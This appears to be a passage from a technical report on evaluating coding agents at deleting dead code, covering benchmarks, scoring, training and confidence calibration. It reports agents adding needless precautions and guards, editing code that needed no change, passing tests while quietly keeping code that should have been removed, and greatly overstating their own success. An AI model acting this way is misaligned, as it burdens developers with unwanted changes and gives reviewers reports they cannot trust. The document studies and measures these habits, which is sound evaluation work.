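| | Deletion recall | 50.0% | 47.1% | 21.8% |

GPT-6.1 Sol resolved five more tasks when given the file list. Of the other two models, one resolved one more task and the other one fewer, and Qwen's recovery fell by 13.5 percentage points. Knowing which files to open is evidently not enough to determine which lines in them the program still needs.

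With the general request, the agents got nearly as many test files working again (recovery changed by less than 7 points) but left far more of the old code in place (deletion recall fell by 28 to 37 points). Yuan and colleagues conclude that current models don't reliably clean up on their own initiative while repairing a program.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two prompts differ in more than the request to clean up. From the cleanup prompt, the agent also learns that old code is present and what it may look like. The general prompt omits this and includes the instruction to "avoid unrelated edits", so an agent that left a harmless old function alone was arguably following instructions. Either way, an agent asked only for a repair will probably leave obsolete code behind.

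### What RepoClean leaves out

Every RepoClean task contains code that breaks a test. Some of the lines within each task may be harmless, but the researchers do not score those separately, so RepoClean's scores are weak evidence of how well agents find dead code that does no harm. Most dead code, like the idle programs that Sensenmann deletes, probably breaks nothing, which is why it survives. Coding agents also add redundant code, which need not make any test fail. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs through a series of changing specifications, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5% of the series.

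Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *SmellBench*, where they had an agent insert badly structured code into clean projects and kept only cases in which the tests still passed. An agent that changed nothing would also pass those tests, so they checked whether each agent had identified the right function or class, and used a language model to judge whether the fault was gone. The best combination of agent and model passed the tests in 94% of cases but scored only 50 out of 100 for removing the fault. The judge's scores are approximate, since it gave the original clean code 97 rather than 100. A benchmark of harmless dead code could do without a judge, because the researchers would know every line they had inserted and could calculate deletion recall.

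RepoClean's inserted code can also be broken in ways that real leftovers seldom are. Yuan and colleagues reinsert only functions, classes and parts of functions, not the statements outside them. In their example from Jedi, they restore the line `if not is_py3:` without the definition of `is_py3`. Calling the function then stops the program with an undefined-name error, which a basic code checker could find without any rules about Python 2. Code that developers forgot to delete usually still has the definitions it needs, because otherwise somebody would have noticed the error. Such tasks may be easier to diagnose than real cleanup, although the spread of code over 16 files makes them laborious.

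The time limit affects the models unequally. GPT-6 Astra submitted an answer in all 154 of its failures, so extra time would not have helped unless it had kept working. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran out of time in 97 of its 157 failures, and in some of those it was still reading error logs or trying edits. It scored only three tasks below Astra, so the order of the two might well be different with two hours per task.

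The resolution score is strict. An average task has 70 validation test files, and one remaining failure counts the same as 70. That suits a team that wants to merge an agent's change without review. For a team that reviews every change, Astra's average recovery of 73% gives a better idea of how much useful work the agent does, although an engineer would still have to find the rest.

### Building a private test set

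A team can build a test set from its own code and include the cases that RepoClean lacks. It needs code with each of these right answers:

| Kind of case | Right answer | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless dead code | Delete | Developers removed it and nothing broke, or the team planted it |
| Obsolete code that still runs | Delete | The owner confirms that nobody needs the behaviour |
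| Live code that looks dead | Keep | A recorded call, or a reference the search missed |
| Code whose callers may lie outside the files provided | Cannot tell | The team knows what it has withheld |

The function `build_tax_report` belongs in the last row if the agent can read only the main repository, and in the row above if it can also read the scheduler's configuration. The team should also record whether dead code is unused or unreachable, since GPT-4o did much better on unreachable code in Chen and colleagues' tests.

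Past cleanups are a convenient source of removable code. Supermodel Tools, a company that sells code analysis, searched GitHub for merged pull requests that mentioned removing dead code. It gave an agent the version from just before the deletion and treated the deleted functions, classes and constants as the right answers. A diff also shows moved or rewritten lines as deletions, so it is not a safe guide on its own. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) estimates from 120 TypeScript projects that counting such lines as deleted would add three false deletions for every four real ones. The team should look for each deleted item elsewhere in the new version before labelling it dead.

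Planted dead code is easier to label but may be too easy to find. In Supermodel's tests, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 with ordinary search tools found 39% of the 102 dead items planted in a small application. In a comparison on ten real projects, the same agent found none of the items that developers had removed. The company has an interest in showing that ordinary search fails, and the model is old, but a test set made only of planted code would clearly have made the agent look better.

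Past cleanups do not identify which code is live. In Directus, one of those projects, Supermodel's analysis flagged all 15 items that the developers had removed, but these made up only 0.6% of everything it flagged. The roughly 2,500 other items were not necessarily mistakes, because the developers had never claimed to remove all the dead code. A team can count wrong deletions only in code that it has confirmed to be live.

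Good examples of live code that looks dead are functions that a framework calls, plugins loaded by name, and handlers for requests from another company's system. Code from rejected deletions is even better, because it has already misled a person or a tool. Meta reviews the false alarms that engineers catch in SCARF's proposed deletions and uses them to improve the analysis. A team that records its rejected deletions can take test cases from them.

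The set should also include repositories with nothing to remove, since agents tend to make changes when asked to, even when none are needed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. Depending on the model, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a smaller experiment of the same kind, in which all four models edited correct code in most runs.

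### Scoring the answers

Suppose a test set has 100 removable items and 100 live ones. One agent misses 20 of the removable items and deletes nothing live, while another finds every removable item but also deletes 20 live ones. Both classify 90% of the items correctly, but few teams would want the second agent. Testers should therefore report wrong deletions as a share of live items and missed deletions as a share of removable items.

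"Cannot tell" needs a column of its own. If the team counted it as an error, the agent would do better by guessing. If the team counted it as "keep", a careful agent would look the same as one that had confidently misjudged dead code as live. Invented results for a slightly larger set might look like this:

| | Delete | Keep | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removable (100)** | 70 | 10 | 20 |
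| **Live but looks dead (120)** | 6 | 90 | 24 |

This agent wrongly deleted 5% of the live items and wrongly kept 10% of the removable ones. It left 44 items for a person to decide. The team would score items whose right answer is "cannot tell" in a third row and count both "delete" and "keep" as overconfident.

Telling an agent that it may leave code alone can make it too passive, so the team should check the instruction's effect on both rows. Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug first and then either fix it or leave the code alone. On bugs that developers had already fixed, GPT-5.4 Mini correctly left the code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. But the same instruction also raised the share of cases in which the model wrongly did nothing, from 77.3% to 93.6%, on bugs that still needed work because an earlier fix was faulty.

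The share of an agent's deletions that are wrong also depends on the proportion of candidates that are live code. At the error rates in the table, an agent given 900 removable candidates and 100 live ones would delete 630 removable items and 5 live ones, so fewer than 1% of its deletions would be wrong. Given 100 removable candidates and 900 live ones, it would delete 70 removable items and 45 live ones, so 39% of its deletions would be wrong. To judge the risk of accepting a deletion, the team needs to estimate this proportion in its own codebase, which it can do by having engineers check a random sample of candidates.

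### How many cases the set needs

The agent in the table wrongly deleted 6 of 120 live items (5%), but another 120 items would probably give a somewhat different number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a measured rate *r* from *n* independent cases as √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 120), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate, from 1.1% to 8.9%.

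This formula is unreliable when errors are rare. The Wilson interval works better with small counts, and free software, such as the library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), can calculate it. For 6 errors in 120, the interval is 2.3% to 10.5%, so the agent's true rate of wrong deletions could be twice the measured 5%. Miller's formula also gives a rough sample size. To measure a rate near 5% to within 2 points, the team would need about 460 live cases. Halving that margin would take four times as many.

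A perfect score, such as DoorDash's 50 removals without a regression, also leaves the true error rate uncertain. As a rule of thumb, when a test of *n* cases shows no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, a team therefore needs about 300 live cases without a wrong deletion.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent. Ten handlers in one plugin system are not, because an agent that misunderstands how the system loads its plugins will probably get all ten wrong. Repeated runs on one case are not independent either. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, ran agents five times on each of 25 pull requests with planted defects. One configuration, which used a checker sold by Wynter's company, succeeded in 69% of the 125 runs. The Wilson interval, which treats the runs as independent, was 60% to 76%. An interval that treated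 each pull request as a unit was wider, at 54% to 82%.

The same caution applies to RepoClean. The simple confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's 23% runs from about 17% to 29%, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because tasks from the same project may share much of their code. One project, WeasyPrint, supplies 17 of the 200 tasks, and Yuan and colleagues remove a task as a duplicate only if its reinserted code is identical to another's. A team building its own set learns more from 100 cases in 50 unrelated modules than from 100 cases in five.

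## Testing whether agents remove all of the target and nothing else

An agent can find the right code to delete but leave part of it behind, or delete too much around it. Ebrahimi and colleagues studied both errors in July 2026. They compared models' bug fixes with the developers' own, checked whether fixes that passed the tests had removed the old code, and built CanItDelete, a benchmark in which deletion is the whole task.

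### Bug fixes that keep what developers removed

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on issue reports from open-source Python projects. As Gloaguen and colleagues explain, its makers collected pull requests that resolved a reported issue and kept those with at least one test that failed before the developer's change and passed afterwards. Engineers then rejected tasks with vague reports or overly strict tests. An agent receives the report and the old code, and solves the task if its patch passes the tests.

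The reference patches for 377 of the tasks delete code, not counting test files or lines that reappear in the same function or class. Ebrahimi and colleagues took five models' patches from a public leaderboard, all submitted in the second half of 2025 and produced with the same agent software. They compared the models on 197 of these tasks that all five solved and 57 that all five failed.

On the solved tasks, mean deletion recall, the share of developer-removed lines that the model also removed, ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The median was 100% for every model, so the missed deletions came from fewer than half of the tasks. The models also deleted lines that the developers had kept, and on average only 66% to 74% of the lines they deleted were also deleted in the reference patch.

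Failure to find the code explains part of the gap. The models edited the right file for over 92% of the lines that developers deleted, and the right function or class for 68% to 74%, but they deleted only 45% to 52% of the exact lines. The exact-line figures are lower than the mean recall because they pool the lines from all tasks, which gives tasks with long deletions more weight.

An invented example shows what a model may write instead of deleting. This function prepares a user's name for display:

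```python
def display_name(user):
    name = user.name.strip()
    name = name.title()
    return name
```

Python's `title` capitalises the first letter of each word and puts the rest in lower case, so Ann McDonald complains that the site calls her "Ann Mcdonald". The developer deletes the line with `title`. A model might keep it behind a new condition:

```python
def display_name(user):
    name = user.name.strip()
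    if "Mc" not in name:
        name = name.title()
    return name
```

Both versions pass a test that uses Ann McDonald's name, but the second still turns "Mia DeLuca" into "Mia Deluca". The newly indented line, like a moved line, appears in a diff as a deletion, although the old logic is still there.

Ebrahimi and colleagues call this pattern Guard-and-Go and found it in 494 of 1,703 passing patches (29.0%). A language model sorted the patches and had to quote both the retained lines and the new condition. The figure is not limited to the 377 tasks that clearly called for a deletion. The model labelled 2,358 passing and failing patches, and at least 473 of them must come from other tasks.

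The researchers identified ten forms of Guard-and-Go. The most common made up 40% of the cases they could classify. In this form, the condition handles the reported input and the old code still runs for every other input, as in `display_name`. In another form, the patch catches the error that the old code raises and returns a default value. In ten cases, the new condition turned the old code into unreachable, dead code.

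### A check that fails if the old code remains

Many of these patches pass ordinary tests because the tests check the reported behaviour but not whether the old code was removed. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore wrote "deletion-sensitive" checks for tasks where deletions made up at least a quarter of the reference patch.

They first grouped the deleted lines into units, such as a condition or a complete `if` block, and scored each unit. Units scored highly if they controlled what the program did next or did not reappear elsewhere in the patch. A lone import scored below zero, because developers usually remove imports as a side effect of another deletion. The highest-scoring unit in each task became the target.

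Existing tests covered 24 of the 63 targets. For the other 39, the researchers wrote checks that read the source file without running it and fail if the target's lines are still there. If the same text also belongs elsewhere in the file, the check looks only inside the relevant function or class. To be valid, a check had to fail on the original code and pass on the developer's version, and 34 did both.

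Four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then attempted the 34 tasks. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, but only 57 (41.9%) also passed the deletion-sensitive check. The other 29, about a third of the 86, had kept the target. Each model's pass rate fell by 17.6 to 23.5 percentage points when the check was added. The drop would probably be smaller across all deletion-heavy tasks, because the researchers had excluded the 24 whose targets the original tests already covered.

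Keeping the code can be a valid repair, as Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge, and SWE-bench tasks contain no instruction to delete code. Suppose the site's owners want "ann smith" to appear as "Ann Smith". Deleting the call to `title` would then cause a regression, and a good fix would keep it for names typed entirely in lower case. A deletion-sensitive check would reject that fix. It could also accept a bad fix that renamed the variable but kept the old logic, because the code would no longer match the text the check searches for.

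The 29 attempts are therefore departures from the developers' solutions, and some of them may be good. To find the faulty ones, someone would have to try inputs that the tests omit, such as Mia DeLuca's name, and know what the program should do with them. The objection is much weaker when removal is itself the requirement. If a company asks an agent to remove a stale feature flag, a patch that keeps the old branch has missed a deletion even if the program works, and a check of the source text can easily detect it.

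### CanItDelete

To fix a bug, an agent has to find the right place and often has to add code as well as delete it. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed CanItDelete to test deletion without those complications. Each of its 200 tasks gives the model a complete file and a short request, and the reference patch only deletes lines. The typical file has 1,551 lines, of which the model should remove 34 in four separate places.

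The tasks come from popular Python and JavaScript projects. The researchers collected 74,485 file edits that only deleted lines and ranked them by

*d* = (*p*<sub>L</sub> + *p*<sub>C</sub> + *p*<sub>H</sub>) / 3,

where the three terms are the edit's percentile ranks for the length of the file, the number of deleted lines and the number of separate places. They kept the 200 highest-ranked edits, with at most one file from each commit.

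A program scores the outputs without a language model as judge. It treats each occurrence of a repeated line separately, so deleting the wrong copy earns no credit. It parses the code to ignore differences in formatting and ordinary comments. It also looks for targets that the model has only disabled, for example by commenting them out or putting them under `if False`. An output succeeds only if the whole target is gone and the remaining executable code matches the developer's version. A model therefore fails if it also removes an import that the deletion left unused but the developer overlooked.

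Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 79.0% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 74.0%, a gap of ten tasks that could easily be due to chance. Four models with downloadable weights scored between 65% and 67%, and the weakest of the twelve models, Qwen3-30B, scored 18.0%. In 69.8% of failures across all twelve, the model left some of the target in place.

We can infer little about everyday deletions from these rates, because the researchers chose the hardest edits. The models may also have seen the edited files in training, which would make the tasks easier. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, drafted the requests from the original file and the reference patch. A language model and one of the researchers checked that each request covered the whole deletion and that a reader could locate every part of it. The wording may still suit GPT-5.6 Sol better than the other models, and measuring how much would require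 a comparison with requests written by people.

### Four levels of help

To find out why models fail, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave five of them increasing amounts of help. Each level includes the help from the levels before it:

1. **Request only.** The model gets the file and the short request.
2. **Explicit deletion.** The prompt demands complete removal and forbids guards, commented-out code and other workarounds.
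3. **Regions.** The prompt names the functions or regions that contain the target.
4. **Exact lines.** The prompt marks every line to delete and tells the model to preserve everything else.

| Success rate | Request only | Explicit deletion | Regions | Exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
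| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 cover only 173 tasks, because of technical failures at the model's provider.

Forbidding workarounds made almost no difference, so the models had probably understood that they should delete the code. Naming the regions helped GLM-5.2 but did little for most of the others, which suggests that they could already find roughly the right places. Only giving them the exact lines helped every model. The main difficulty was evidently deciding which lines in a region belonged to the target. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that a list of files did little for two of their three models.

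### Why a single pass rate is misleading

Giving agents the exact lines to delete prevented most missed deletions, but agents still changed other code. The next table divides the failures into outputs that left some of the target and outputs that removed all of it but also changed something else, usually by deleting too much.

| | Some target left: request only | Some target left: exact lines | Other code changed: request only | Other code changed: exact lines |
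|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.5% | 0.6% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.0% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 26.0% |

Most missed deletions come from misjudging whether a line must go, and marking the lines removes the need for that judgement. The marks also show where to stop, but a model can still change other code while it edits the file. GPT-5.6 Sol changed other code in 32 tasks without the marks and in 33 with them. An ordinary script can delete an exact list of lines without touching anything else, so a team could have the model propose the lines and a script delete them.

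When given the exact lines, Qwen3-235B solved 63 more tasks. The number of tasks in which it left target code behind fell by 74, but the number in which it removed the target and also changed other code rose by 11. The pass rate alone doesn't show this increase, which matters because over-deletion is usually the more harmful error.

Despite the exchange, Qwen3-235B changed other code in a smaller share of its complete deletions with the marks than without them. Without the marks, it removed the whole target in 91 tasks and changed other code in 41 of those (45%). With the marks, it removed the whole target in 165 tasks and changed other code in 52 (32%). The scoring program counts an output in the second group only if the whole target is gone, so a model that rarely finishes a deletion will have few outputs in that group.

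From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of incomplete deletions fell from 114 to 20, while the number of complete deletions with other changes rose from 14 to 32. But by the same calculation, the share of complete deletions that included other changes was similar, at 16% for GPT-4.1 and 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers should therefore report missed deletions as a share of all tasks, and over-deletions as a share of the tasks in which the model removed the whole target.

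### Results for newer models

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) report more favourable results for agents' edits, based on 18 models including GPT-6 Astra. They divided patches that had passed the tests into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the blocks in agents' patches were unneeded, compared with 14% in developers' patches.

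The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation, so a patch's length is poor evidence that an agent has changed too much. This weakens Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that 61% of passing Guard-and-Go patches were longer than the developers' patches.

The study does not contradict their main result, because undoing an agent's edits cannot reveal code that the agent should have deleted but didn't. The guard in `display_name` would count as needed, since undoing it brings back the reported bug.

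Goel and colleagues also tried to remove the unneeded blocks, and faced the familiar trade-off between leaving unneeded code and removing needed code. When they asked each model to justify every block and drop any it could not justify, the models dropped 35.5% of the unneeded blocks and broke 1.8% of the patches. Undoing every block that the agent's and the project's tests did not require removed 67.3% of the unneeded blocks but broke 10.9% of the patches.

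Newer models still add needless precautions. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models tasks containing a fact that made some precaution unnecessary, such as that the program could regenerate a lost file. The share of runs in which a model took the precaution anyway ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. These precautions include backups and repeated tests as well as guards in the code, so the percentages don't measure how often models retained code. Of the runs with a needless precaution, 92.7% still completed the task. Developers would have accepted 38% of such results without changes, compared with 78% of the others.

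Records of everyday work also suggest that agents delete less than people, but these records are harder to interpret. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that people's pull requests on GitHub removed more code than agents'. People's pull requests also added more code and changed more files, so the difference may come from the kind of work people keep for themselves. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) found a much larger gap in nine repositories of computer-checkable mathematics, where people were between 8 and 86 times as likely as agents to remove definitions.

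Reviewers seem to like deletions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow programs, found that the odds of developers merging a fix were 1.3 times as high for every ten-percentage-point increase in deleted lines' share of the changes. This correlation does not show that deleting more would get a given fix accepted.

### Why models keep code

One possible cause is a bias toward adding rather than removing, which models learn from people. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite experiments in which people showed this bias and a study that found it in English text. Language models also showed it in most of the tests in *More is More* (2024), such as improving a soup recipe. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to shorten summaries when asked to improve them, so the bias depends on the task.

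Agents also tend to act when they should do nothing. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents on bugs that had already been fixed, the agents often edited the code even after recognising that the bug was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised this in about 80% of runs, whether or not the prompt mentioned that it could make no changes. But it left the code alone in 80.5% of runs when the prompt mentioned that option and in only 65.5% when the prompt did not. The researchers suspect that models learn this habit because most of their training tasks require a change.

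A bias towards action could explain why models delete too much and add unnecessary guards. It cannot by itself explain why they miss deletions, because keeping an old line is inaction. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore combine the two explanations and suggest that models act by adding code.

Repairs to small functions fit that suggestion. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs fixable by changing one or two lines. Among 530 successful repairs that changed far more than necessary, 64.2% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess changes by about a third and slightly raised the success rate. In a cleanup, however, that instruction might encourage a model to keep obsolete code.

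Training on test results may also fail to discourage these habits. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, consider a point at which every available action has the same chance *c* of leading to success. If π(*a*) is the probability that the model chooses action *a*, this point contributes the following to the training update:

Σ *c* ∇π(*a*) = *c* ∇ Σ π(*a*) = *c* ∇1 = 0

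If a deletion and a guard both pass the tests, a model trained only on those tests does not learn to prefer the deletion. When all actions earn the same reward, the expected reward depends only on the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1, so training cannot raise the reward by favouring one action over another.

The experiments behind this argument mostly concern agents that run too many tests, so applying it to retained code is an extrapolation. The two choices also had different pass rates in the leaderboard data, where 72.2% of Guard-and-Go patches passed, compared with 85.2% of patches that removed or replaced most of the old code. Unless models mainly use guards on harder tasks, training on test results should push them somewhat towards deletion.

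### Teaching a model to delete

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that models are trained on too few examples of deletion. In a pilot, they trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on a general mixture of coding data, and a second copy on the same mixture plus 12,821 deletion examples, which made up 0.7% of the training text.

| | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
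| CanItDelete: success | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: some target left | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: other code changed | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified: success | 25.4% | 30.7% |

The second copy left target code behind less often, but only about half of that improvement came from successful deletions. In the other half, the model removed the whole target but also changed something else.

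The gain on SWE-bench Verified is harder to attribute to deletion. More than 2,800 of the added examples were repairs across whole repositories, and that practice might have helped even if none of them had involved deletion. A third copy, trained on the same number of examples without deletions, would have separated the two effects. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

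Scores on two other editing benchmarks, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, barely changed, but the EDIT-Bench result is weak evidence that the extra over-deletion did no harm elsewhere. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) found that 59% of EDIT-Bench's low-coverage test suites would not detect changes outside the part the model was supposed to edit.

The training method may matter as much as the examples. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to make small repairs. When it learned by imitating correct repairs, it fixed 93.2% of the kinds of bugs it was trained on but only 45.8% of other kinds. When it learned by trial and error, with a reward for small repairs that passed the tests, it fixed 78.2% of the other kinds and kept its general coding ability.

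That reward would need changes before anyone used it to teach deletion. A repair that passed the tests earned 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, which is the size of the model's change minus the size of the known fix, so a change smaller than the known fix earned more than the fix itself. If the known fix deleted a forty-line block and the tests also accepted a one-line guard that skipped the block, the guard would earn the higher reward.

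## Measuring whether an agent's confidence tracks correctness

Some deletions will be wrong however a team trains its models, and few teams can inspect every change closely. If agents were less confident about their wrong changes than about their right ones, reviewers could start with the changes the agent was least sure of. The agent in the invented example was 95% confident that `build_tax_report` was dead code. How useful that figure is depends on how often the agent is right when it claims 95% confidence, and on whether it reports lower confidence when it is wrong.

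### Four ways to get a confidence score

| Score | How to get it | Invented example for a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Record how probable each token was when the model wrote it | The tokens of the edit have an average probability of 0.96 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | The model answers "95%" |
| Agreement among samples | Run the task several times and compare the results | Four of five runs delete the function |
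| A second model's rating | Ask another model to judge the finished change | The other model gives the deletion an 80% chance of being right |

A language model produces token probabilities as it generates text, because at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. The other three scores take extra requests. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* that each method has a drawback: not every provider reveals token probabilities, repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and a confidence number stated by the model may reflect habits of language more than uncertainty.

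### Three measures, worked out on ten changes

Suppose an agent submits ten cleanups. It gives five of them a 90% chance of being correct and the other five a 60% chance.

| Stated confidence | Changes | Correct | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 60% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from the actual success rate. It groups predictions with similar confidence into bins and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

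ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub> / *N*) × |acc<sub>k</sub> − conf<sub>k</sub>|

Here *N* is the number of predictions, *n*<sub>k</sub> the number in bin *k*, acc<sub>k</sub> the share of them that were correct, and conf<sub>k</sub> their average confidence. For the ten cleanups, the error is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.6| = 0.35.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence *p*<sub>i</sub> and the outcome *y*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a correct change and 0 for an incorrect one:

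Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>)²

A correct change stated at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and an incorrect one adds 0.81. At 60%, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 3.25. Dividing by the ten changes gives a Brier score of 0.325, where lower is better. If a change has probability *q* of being correct, stating *c* gives an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)². This is smallest when *c* = *q*, so an agent gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

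AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct change has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes this as

AUROC = P(*C*⁺ > *C*⁻) + ½ P(*C*⁺ = *C*⁻),

where *C*⁺ is the confidence of the correct change and *C*⁻ that of the incorrect one. Four correct and six incorrect cleanups make 24 pairs. The correct one has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the correct one has lower confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

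The next table compares the agent's predictions with two alternatives. One uses 40%, the average success rate, for every prediction. The other replaces each number the agent stated with the actual success rate in the cases where it stated that number.

| Predictions | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 90% or 60% | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.71 |
| Always 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
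| Rescaled: 60% or 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Predictions of 40% for every cleanup would be perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the cleanups are correct. They wouldn't discriminate between correct and incorrect cleanups, though, since every pair would be a tie. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, warn that calibration error can be misleadingly low for this reason. The constant predictions also have a better Brier score than the agent's stated confidences. Researchers therefore often report a Brier skill score, 1 − Brier / (*r*(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the average success rate. It is zero for the constant predictions, −0.35 for the agent's stated confidences and 0.17 for the rescaled ones.

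Good calibration on single deletions does not carry over to a whole cleanup. Suppose an agent deletes 20 functions, and each deletion has a 95% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If every deletion depends on the same premise, such as that no other repository calls this module, the deletions are either all correct or all wrong, and the chance is 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves the general point and finds that errors at different steps of real agent runs are linked. A team that accepts or rejects whole cleanups should therefore ask the agent for its confidence in the whole cleanup.

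### Predictions before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can predict their own success. They drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks typically require changes to several files in a real project. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but not run the tests.

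Before the work, this second agent saw only the task and the repository. Afterward, it also saw the finished patch. In a variant of the later review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

| Model (actual success) | Time of prediction | Average prediction | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
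| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

In the ordinary review after the work, the agents predicted success at two to three and a half times the actual rate. They barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Their Brier scores were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Always predicting each model's average success rate would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

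The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance, but the AUROC figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes. For the review after the work, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Both intervals include 0.5, which is chance level, so the agents may have had no ability to tell successes from failures, or a moderately useful one.

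Faulty tasks may also have made the agents look worse than they were. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) cites a July 2026 audit in which OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be broken, partly because their prompts were vague or misleading. A sensible patch can fail such a task. In the extreme case where 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and all 30 were wrongly counted as failures, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%. These are still below the agents' predictions, though only slightly for Claude. Wrong labels also tend to pull AUROC towards 0.5, so the agents may discriminate better on sound tasks.

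Tests can be too lenient as well. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 212 tasks where developers later had to fix a defect related to the original change. The models solved the task and avoided that defect in only 6% to 25% of cases. An agent that predicts only whether its patch will pass the tests can be well calibrated and still overestimate how good the patch is.

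### Falling confidence during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for a prediction after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's steps. Average confidence fell in all three models, and Claude's dropped from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate. But confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones. A team that stopped Claude's runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

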